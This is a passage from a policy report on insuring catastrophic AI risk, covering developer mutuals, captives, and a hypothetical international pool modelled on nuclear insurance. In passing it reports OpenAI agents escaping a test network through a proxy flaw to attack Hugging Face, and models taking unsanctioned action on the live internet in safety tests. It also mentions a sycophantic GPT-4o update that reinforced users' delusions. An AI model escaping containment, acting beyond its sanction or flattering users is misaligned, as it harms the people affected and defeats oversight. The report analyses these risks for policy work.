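The proposals differ in how much they depend on risk estimates. Bond investors need a convincing estimate before they commit money, because they could invest elsewhere. A mutual can start with a guess and return the surplus if it has charged too much, as the American nuclear pool does. Residual liability needs no estimate in advance, since developers pay only after an accident. Weil's punitive damages require a court to estimate the risk after each near miss, when it has at least some evidence of what went wrong.

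CSIS wants a federal database of AI incidents to come before any backstop, which it warns would otherwise be "authorized in the dark". The database would combine voluntary, anonymous reports with compulsory reports of severe incidents. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These reports should help insurers price smaller accidents and study near misses, but enough data on catastrophes might not exist until after a disaster.

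*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* also predicts that reinsurance pools will form only after the market has more data, but the pool it describes would serve insurers of the many companies that use AI. The paper says the membership of such a pool is hard to define. A pool that covered only a handful of frontier developers would avoid that difficulty.

### Developers that would rather insure themselves

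A developer with $100 billion can pay a $2 billion claim without insurance, and may prefer not to pay the premium. OpenAI, which had raised nearly $60 billion, discussed forming a captive insurer, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek account of the Financial Times report on OpenAI's insurance. The article adds that Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for internet-related liabilities.

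Trout's case for barring captives concerns developers' judgment as well as their ability to pay. Competition may push a developer to release a model too soon, and the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger. An outside insurer makes them pay a premium now instead of facing only a possible loss later. This is plausible, but even a premium of 10% of the limit would come to $200 million a year on a $2 billion policy, probably too little to change the plans of a company earning tens of billions. If the law made cover compulsory, the insurer's power to refuse it would matter more than the premium.

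Rich developers may also have reasons to buy some insurance voluntarily. Hindustan Times reports that insurers sell policies to the largest AI companies partly to reassure regulators and investors, since even a small policy shows that an outsider has assessed the risk. But a developer that buys insurance for this reason can choose the insurer that asks for the fewest changes.

### Who would control the mutual

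Members of a mutual have a reason to prevent one another's accidents, but they may also share an interest in weak safety rules. Trout gives an example from ordinary negligence law, under which courts often judge a company's care against industry practice. If all the main developers belonged to one mutual, it could reduce claims by keeping the industry's standards low. Strict liability removes that advantage, because developers would owe damages even if they had followed industry practice.

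Trout argues that mutuals have the best record among insurers of preventing losses. The nuclear industry's experience offers some support. When one utility ignored warnings from INPO's inspectors, they sent the warnings to its board and to the NRC, which helped get the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed. That worked partly because a public regulator could act on the warnings. A mutual of AI developers would need a similar authority to turn to. It would also need independent directors or outside reinsurers with enough money at risk to object to weak rules.

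If cover were compulsory and the largest developers ran the only insurer, they could also be too strict, demanding safeguards that smaller competitors couldn't afford. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. He has an interest in objecting because Cohere competes with them, but the objection would be stronger against an insurer that could stop a rival from operating by refusing to cover it.

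A joint underwriting association would be less prone to both problems, because ordinary insurers would bear the risk. Trout expects it to charge more than a mutual and spend less on preventing accidents. Those drawbacks may be worth accepting if the alternative is a mutual that developers control without effective outside supervision.

### Private rules in place of public ones

Some critics worry that if insurers supervise developers, governments will put off learning to do it themselves. Trout takes this concern seriously but replies that private rules can lead to public ones, as when insurers lobbied for laws requiring airbags in cars. He also thinks private supervision works better when companies fear that the government will step in.

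Insurers might also lobby against laws that would make their customers liable for more harm. Trout points out that lawyers for injured people lobby too, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found little sign of insurers' influence. A single mutual might lobby more effectively than those insurers did, since its members would include some of the world's richest companies.

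CSIS acknowledges that private insurers are not democratically accountable and have no duty to consider the public interest. It defends their role mainly because legislation has often been slow or politically impossible. This is a good reason to use insurance while there are no laws, but not to limit what later laws may require. Trout's risk-based fee leaves the government with the most control over which dangers developers must address, because officials would choose the survey's questions.

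### What is under way in late 2026

No developers' mutual or AI catastrophe pool appears to be operating or being formed. Hindustan Times reports that some industry officials have called for the American government to provide a liability backstop.

The closest the large American developers have come to an insurance pool is a plan for a standards body. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wants a mostly industry-funded organisation to test the most powerful models before release. The body would not pay claims, but an insurer could use its test results as a condition of cover.

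David Sacks, a member of a new White House task force on AI, wrote that if staff reported a safety problem under the industry's voluntary agreement on controls, an insurer might in some circumstances use that report to deny cover to the company's directors and officers. Executives who feared losing their cover would have a reason to fix the problem, but also to discourage staff from reporting it.

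China has gone further in using the state to expand AI insurance. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance in priority technologies, including AI, and chose three regions for trials. CSIS says the aim is to speed up adoption. The Chinese insurance policies it mentions cover claims over intellectual property, portraits and reputation, not catastrophes.

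*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* predicts that smaller changes will come before any public programme in the United States. Examples are lower coverage limits for failures at AI suppliers, new exclusions, and captive or group insurers in industries that rely on the same few models.

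## An international AI pool set against the nuclear one

Most of the proposals for mutuals, bonds and backstops are national, so they don't settle how insurers in different countries would share the losses from an AI catastrophe. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) looks to nuclear liability and other international schemes for ways to compensate people harmed by AI built abroad, but deliberately does not design an institution. This section describes a hypothetical pool. Its structure follows the nuclear pools, but its figures and its rules for AI are invented.

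### The design in eight steps

| Step | Nuclear practice | Invented AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Nuclear material causes damage | One failure, theft or misuse of a listed model leads to at least $500 million of claims worldwide |
| Exclusion | Ordinary policies exclude contamination | Ordinary policies exclude certified AI events |
| National pools | Members commit fixed sums that they may not reinsure privately | The same rule, with each pool insuring developers against claims in its own country |
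| Reciprocal shares | Foreign pools choose how much of each plant to accept | Each of four pools takes a quarter of every policy |
| Inspection | Insurers' engineers survey plants | One team inspects every developer for all four pools |
| Refusals | A pool may decline a plant | All four pools decline the activities on a published list |
| Claims | Courts in the country of the accident hear them | Courts in the country of the harm hear them, and the local pool handles payment |
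| State layers | Treaties add public money above the operator's cover | Governments pay claims the pools can't, then recover the money from developers |

An insurer can recognise radioactive contamination on the first day, however small the damage, but may need months to recognise an AI event defined by its size. Suppose a flawed update makes a model approve forged invoices at 5,000 firms, which lose $200,000 each. The total is $1 billion, but if only 1,000 firms notice in the first month, known losses are $200 million and ordinary insurers can't tell whether the exclusion applies. In this design, they pay claims until a panel certifies the event, and the pool then refunds them. Excluding every loss from a listed model would be simpler but would remove cover for small mistakes that ordinary insurers can handle.

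CSIS argues that the law creating an American backstop should specify in advance which model failures qualify, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event. An international pool would need the same rules in every member country, and a joint panel would have to certify events instead of one government's official.

The design also assumes a law like the one Trout proposes, which would make the developer solely liable for the event. That law would have to override existing contracts. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A firm that paid $60,000 in fees over that period and lost $200,000 could recover at most $60,000, so insuring the developer would do little for the firm.

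Each pool covers claims in its own country so that every pool has risks to exchange. If pools instead insured the developers based in their countries, the American pool would start with most of the risk, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply about 80% of the market. The other pools would take shares of American policies and have little risk of their own to offer in return.

A single inspection team would make it easier to examine restricted models. CSIS cites a Gallagher Re analysis that found insurers can't evaluate frontier models from public benchmarks when developers limit access, as Anthropic has done with Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. A developer might admit ten vetted specialists working for all the pools, but not a separate team from each insurer.

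The pools would also need a rule for dividing money between countries. If courts in one country upheld $3 billion of claims and the pools paid them immediately, only $1 billion of their $4 billion would remain for claimants in the other three. The pools could make partial payments until they had a reasonable estimate of claims in all four countries.

Tran finds considerable academic support for compensating victims of opaque technology without proof of fault, but much less for state funding, because AI companies would keep their profits while the public bore their losses. Public funding was easier to justify for the international schemes that compensated people for COVID-19 vaccine injuries, because the vaccines met an urgent public need. Recovering the money from AI developers would partly address the unfairness, if they could still pay after the catastrophe.

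Governments would also have to agree on how much each contributes. Tran expects countries with small AI industries to object to paying for larger and riskier systems elsewhere, as some did over nuclear reactors. The nuclear fund created in 1997 sets contributions largely by reactor capacity, and an AI fund could set them by computing power. Even then, a victim in a country with no pool would get nothing. Tran warns that high minimum levels of cover could exclude countries with little capital or small insurance markets.

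### The same defect in four countries

Suppose each of the four pools has $1 billion. An AI system causes a blackout in one country, and courts there uphold $3 billion of claims. The local pool alone could pay only a third of that. If all four share the loss equally, each pays $750 million and the victims are paid in full.

Now suppose a defect in one widely used model causes $3 billion of claims in each country. Claims total $12 billion and the pools have $4 billion, so victims receive a third of what they are owed, the same as if the pools had never reinsured one another.

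| Countries with $3 billion of claims each | Total claims | Share paid without reciprocal reinsurance | Share paid with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $3 billion | 33% | 100% |
| Two | $6 billion | 33% | 67% |
| Three | $9 billion | 33% | 44% |
| Four | $12 billion | 33% | 33% |

CSIS describes a pool in this position as "one large insured rather than a thousand small ones". The pools could still collect premiums, inspect developers and pay a third of the claims, but exchanging shares would add nothing.

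Sharing can leave some victims worse off. If claims were $1 billion in one country and $3 billion in each of the other three, the first country's pool could pay its own victims in full. Under equal treatment, the four pools would pay 40% of all claims, and the first country's victims would receive $600 million less. A government that expected its citizens to suffer less than others might insist that its pool pay them first, and the arrangement would then fail when several countries needed it.

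The value of the exchange therefore depends on how often large losses stay in one country. Suppose each country has a 1% chance per year of a $3 billion local loss, and a 0.5% chance per year of a shared event that causes a $3 billion loss in each of the four at once. Without reciprocal reinsurance, the expected shortfall is $80 million a year from local losses and $40 million from shared ones. The exchange removes nearly all of the $80 million, or about two-thirds of the total. If local losses were half as likely and shared losses twice as likely, it would remove only about one-third.

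To pay $12 billion, each pool would need $3 billion in capital instead of $1 billion. If investors wanted 8% a year for putting the money at risk, the pools' combined yearly cost would rise from $320 million to $960 million, before any claims. Governments could instead promise the other $2 billion in each country, which is why the design needs state layers even if the pools work perfectly.

### Which losses stop at a border

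Trout and colleagues list several ways AI could cause many losses at once. Some of these would affect a whole country but leave foreign pools with money to help.

| Cause | Likely spread |
|---|---|
| A company sets up its own agent badly | Usually that company and the people it serves |
| A court or legislature expands liability | Many companies in one country, few elsewhere |
| A cloud company's regional data centres fail | Users of that region, possibly in several countries |
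| A popular application has a bug | Its customers, wherever they are |
| A leading model has a defect | Most countries at once |
| All leading models share a weakness | Most countries and developers at once |
| Agents from different companies set off a chain of errors | Hard to predict |

Legal changes are the risk best suited to reciprocal reinsurance. A ruling by an American court could produce claims against every developer in the United States, but it wouldn't bind a court in Japan. The American pool would face severe accumulation risk, while the Japanese pool might have no claims. Other countries could later copy the ruling, but their pools would probably have time to raise premiums or change their terms first.

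Cloud failures are harder to classify. Three companies provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents use, but a fault may be confined to one region. Trout and colleagues also note that most application developers keep backups with other model providers. A backup helps much less when a model keeps running but gives harmful answers than when it goes offline. For example, an automatic switch triggered by outages would not have reacted to the 2025 update that made GPT-4o so agreeable that it reinforced some users' delusions. OpenAI withdrew the update a week after releasing it.

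So far, researchers have found and fixed most of the known weaknesses before anyone exploited them on a large scale. Models are also replaced quickly, so an old flaw has less time to build up claims than asbestos did. But nobody has a good estimate of how often AI agents at different companies will disrupt one another. Trout and colleagues believe that no more than 50 people worldwide study such failures full-time.

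Very large losses are probably more likely to cross borders than small ones, since a mistake by one company seldom causes billions of dollars of damage. That is a problem for an international pool, which would exist mainly to pay very large losses.

### Activities the pools might refuse

The pools' refusal to insure a practice can change a developer's behaviour only if the developer can tell which practice they mean. The pools must also be able to see whether the developer is following that practice, and to prove it after a loss. The table applies these three tests to six invented refusals.

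| Refused activity | Can the pools define it? | Can they observe it? | Can they prove it after a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model with dangerous cyber or biological capabilities without agreed security | Yes, with agreed tests and controls | Yes, by inspection | Usually, from access records |
| Publishing such a model's weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing a model's hacking skills, with its safeguards off, on a network with any route to the internet | Yes | Only during inspections | Yes, if network records survive |
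| Letting an agent run critical infrastructure without human supervision | Poorly | Only at the customer's site | Partly, from the agent's logs |
| Letting AI systems build their successors without human approval | Poorly | Rarely | Rarely |
| Running a listed model without tamper-resistant logs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The most useful refusal is probably to deny cover for a dangerous model that lacks security controls. The pools could call a model dangerous if it completed, say, half of an agreed set of hacking tasks without help. A developer might avoid the tests, so the rule should treat an untested model as dangerous. The controls could include limits on who can copy the weights, which inspectors can check before a loss. A theft may leave no trace, but the pools would only have to prove that the controls were missing.

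Small differences in wording would matter. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through a previously unknown flaw in a proxy, the software that controlled their connection to the outside. If the pools had refused to cover tests outside a "secure environment", OpenAI could have argued that it believed its environment was secure. The wording in the table would have applied, because the proxy was a route to the internet.

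That wording would also apply to some useful work. CSIS reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs described by the UK AI Security Institute. Researchers may sometimes need internet access to discover such behaviour. The pools could approve these tests individually, with a low limit and a person ready to disconnect the system.

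"Human supervision" and "human approval" are too vague to be the basis for refusing cover. A manager who approves 1,000 changes a day without reading them has only nominally supervised the system. The pools could instead refuse to cover a narrower act, such as giving a new model access to internal systems before outsiders have tested it.

Most of these refusals would be hard to enforce without good logs, as Trout and colleagues warn about exclusions in general. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report. The pools would need a right to such records in every contract, since they might otherwise have to ask a company for the evidence that decides whether it is covered.

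If a developer did something on the list, the pools should still pay victims, as oil tankers' insurers must up to a limit, and then recover the money from the developer. The pools would also need public authority for the list, because competition law restricts joint refusals to insure.

### Where the nuclear pattern fails

| | Nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | A few companies at known sites | A handful of frontier developers and tens of thousands of companies using their models |
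| Licensing | A reactor needs a licence to run | A developer generally needs none |
| Channelling | Law or insurance directs claims to the operator | The law is unsettled, and contracts leave customers with most of the loss |
| Treaties | Several, with common principles | None that allocates liability |
| Attribution | The damaged plant is usually obvious | Investigators may need the developer's records |
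| Speed of change | Years or decades | Weeks or months |
| Open release | Nobody can download a reactor | Anyone can copy published weights |
| Without insurance | The operator generally may not run the reactor | The developer generally may carry on |

There are few enough frontier developers that inspectors could visit them all, which favours a pool. CSIS objects that damage from a model would appear in a vast number of business systems, with no shared regulator. This objection matters most for detecting an event and counting its victims. Inspectors looking for stolen weights or unsafe tests would still only need to visit the developers.

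Channelling is harder to justify for AI. Reactor operators are usually large companies that control their plants, whereas a start-up may control how an AI agent behaves but be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Tran suggests that choosing the right party to hold liable may be infeasible in practice. A law could name the developer of a listed model, which would settle who pays but might be unfair. Germany and Austria raised a similar objection while governments were drafting the Paris Convention, because channelling can protect a negligent supplier. The AI pools could recover money from a company that misused a model recklessly, but this would give up some of the capacity that channelling saves.

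Openly released models are the biggest exception to the nuclear pattern. Tran describes a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company's potential liability is relatively clear, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. The developer can't recall every copy or see how others have changed the model. An insurer that covered all later uses would have no way to reduce its exposure, so the pools would probably cover only the version the developer released, or refuse to cover the most dangerous releases.

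Treaties could settle some of this, but slowly. Governments adopted the Convention on Supplementary Compensation in 1997, and it came into force in 2015. According to the World Nuclear Association, the United States and France had promoted different agreements for years while other countries waited to see which would prevail. By contrast, CSIS cites figures showing that the time between disclosing a software flaw and its first exploitation fell from over two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026.

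Matching national laws would be a faster start than a treaty. The nuclear pools already accept Chinese risks without one, and a 2014 agreement lets Finland and Russia apply their different nuclear conventions to each other. Four countries could pass laws that define an AI event in similar terms and update the list of models by regulation. They would still need reliable ways to enforce one another's court judgments.

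### What a developer loses without cover

Nuclear operators accept insurers' inspections partly because they generally can't run a reactor without insurance or other financial security. An AI developer could ignore the pools unless a more powerful party required it to have cover.

Many companies already refuse to work with suppliers that can't prove they are insured, so hospitals and banks could use their contracts to require a certificate from the pool from AI suppliers. This would work well on small AI vendors but less well on frontier developers, because even large customers accept liability terms from frontier developers that they would refuse from other suppliers.

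Trout and colleagues point out that financiers won't lease aircraft to airlines that lack adequate insurance. A bank could likewise require insurance before financing a data centre. But a lender mainly wants its money back, so it might require fire insurance but not cover for harm to third parties. Lenders would also have no influence over a developer that raised money by selling shares.

A stock exchange could require listed AI developers to have pool cover or explain why they don't. Anthropic's share prospectus already warns that enough insurance may not exist, which suggests that disclosure alone would change little. Investors would learn more from a notice that the pools had refused to cover a particular activity, and executives might be reluctant to publish one.

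Trout and colleagues recommend that governments recognise effective private standards in their purchasing rules. Governments could go further and buy frontier models only from insured developers. But defence agencies may want the capabilities that the pools consider dangerous, and may demand an exemption.

Access to foreign markets is potentially the strongest route. According to CSIS, the United States and its European allies used access to shipowners' liability insurance in 2012 to stop most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian crude. Without insurance, the ships couldn't unload at most major oil ports. The European Union could likewise require proof of cover from any developer that sells a listed model there. It already has some experience of setting conditions on market access, since its AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

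However, AI models don't all have to pass through a single checkpoint. A government can stop a company from invoicing European customers more easily than it can stop people from downloading published weights. The European Commission also withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, so it shows little sign of wanting to make developers insure larger liabilities.

Insurance supervisors could spread common definitions, but they are at an early stage. On its *Digital innovation* page, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) says only that it will assess in 2026 whether businesses' growing use of AI is changing how insurers cover the risk.

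### If China stays outside

An international pool's list of AI activities that nobody will insure would be hard to reconcile with China's present policy, which is meant to use insurance to speed up AI adoption. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to boost high-quality development of sci-tech insurance* (2026) reports that the March guidelines contain 20 measures. The guidelines call for dedicated insurance products for AI and embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines), according to a translation by Trivium China (2026).

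Chinese insurers are nonetheless building some of the same arrangements. *China advances push for sectoral insurance pools* (2026), from CCPIT, the country's trade promotion council, reports that China is exploring pools for a range of advanced technologies. China Securities Journal (2026) discusses common rules for underwriting and claims, shared data and joint risk control. It quotes Wei Li of Renmin University as saying that technology risks don't follow the law of large numbers and that insurers lack loss data and expertise. She suggests a risk compensation fund and securities that would pass some losses to investors. Western insurers describe the same problems, and several Western proposals include similar remedies.

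Technology insurance in China provided 8 trillion yuan of cover in 2025, up 44%, according to China Daily's *Government departments propose measures to boost the quality of technology insurance* (2026). CSIS describes the 44% as growth in premiums, but it probably refers to the sums insured, across all technologies. The 8 trillion can't be premiums, because China's entire insurance industry collected 5.7 trillion yuan in 2024, according to Skadden's *The Standard Formula* (2025). Shenzhen's draft plan for 2026 to 2028 sets separate targets for cover (more than 5 trillion yuan a year for technology companies) and premium growth (above 10%). Shenzhen also wants a breakthrough in AI insurance, but the plan's main targets include nothing about catastrophes.

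China might accept the financial part of an international pool, as it has with nuclear risks. In July 2026 the national insurance regulator and the Shanghai Municipal People's Government issued *Several Measures for Accelerating the Development of Shanghai* (2026) to make the city an international reinsurance centre. Chinese reinsurers could take shares of foreign AI policies without changing how Chinese developers work.

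Inspection would be much harder. An American developer would probably not show its security arrangements to a team that reported to Chinese insurers, and a Chinese developer would have the same worry about American insurers. Tran expects the rivalry between the two countries to create mistrust and tempt both to leave harm abroad uncompensated, but also thinks the threat of an extreme disaster could briefly make cooperation possible. Until then, each side might accept summary results from its rival's inspectors, but these would give insurers little reason to commit much money.

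China's absence would reduce the pool's influence more than its funds. If one model caused $3 billion of damage in each of five countries, a fifth pool with another $1 billion would still leave victims with only a third of their claims paid. The extra money would matter more if the loss were confined to one country. Four pools could pay 80% of $5 billion in claims there, and five could pay all of it.

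The loss of influence could be more serious. If Chinese developers could do what the pools refused to insure, American developers would press the pools to shorten their list of exclusions. The pools would also have no contract with a Chinese developer whose open model caused damage in a member country. They could leave victims unpaid, or pay them from a levy on insured developers, who would then be subsidising a competitor that had avoided the premiums and inspections.

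### If a large developer stays outside

A large American developer could do more immediate damage to the pool by leaving it. Suppose three developers share the $320 million yearly cost of keeping $4 billion available, or about $107 million each. If one leaves, the pools still need $4 billion to cover the worst loss at either of the other two, so each of them must pay $160 million. That 50% increase could persuade another to leave. The developer most likely to leave would be one that wanted to do something on the list or was rich enough to pay most claims itself.

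The tankers that left the shipowners' clubs show that a business can stay profitable without reputable insurers. Member countries could respond by requiring pool cover for the sale of any listed model. If they let a developer deposit cash instead, as Japan let Tepco do after the country's nuclear pool refused to renew its cover, they would secure some money for victims but give the insurers no say over safety.
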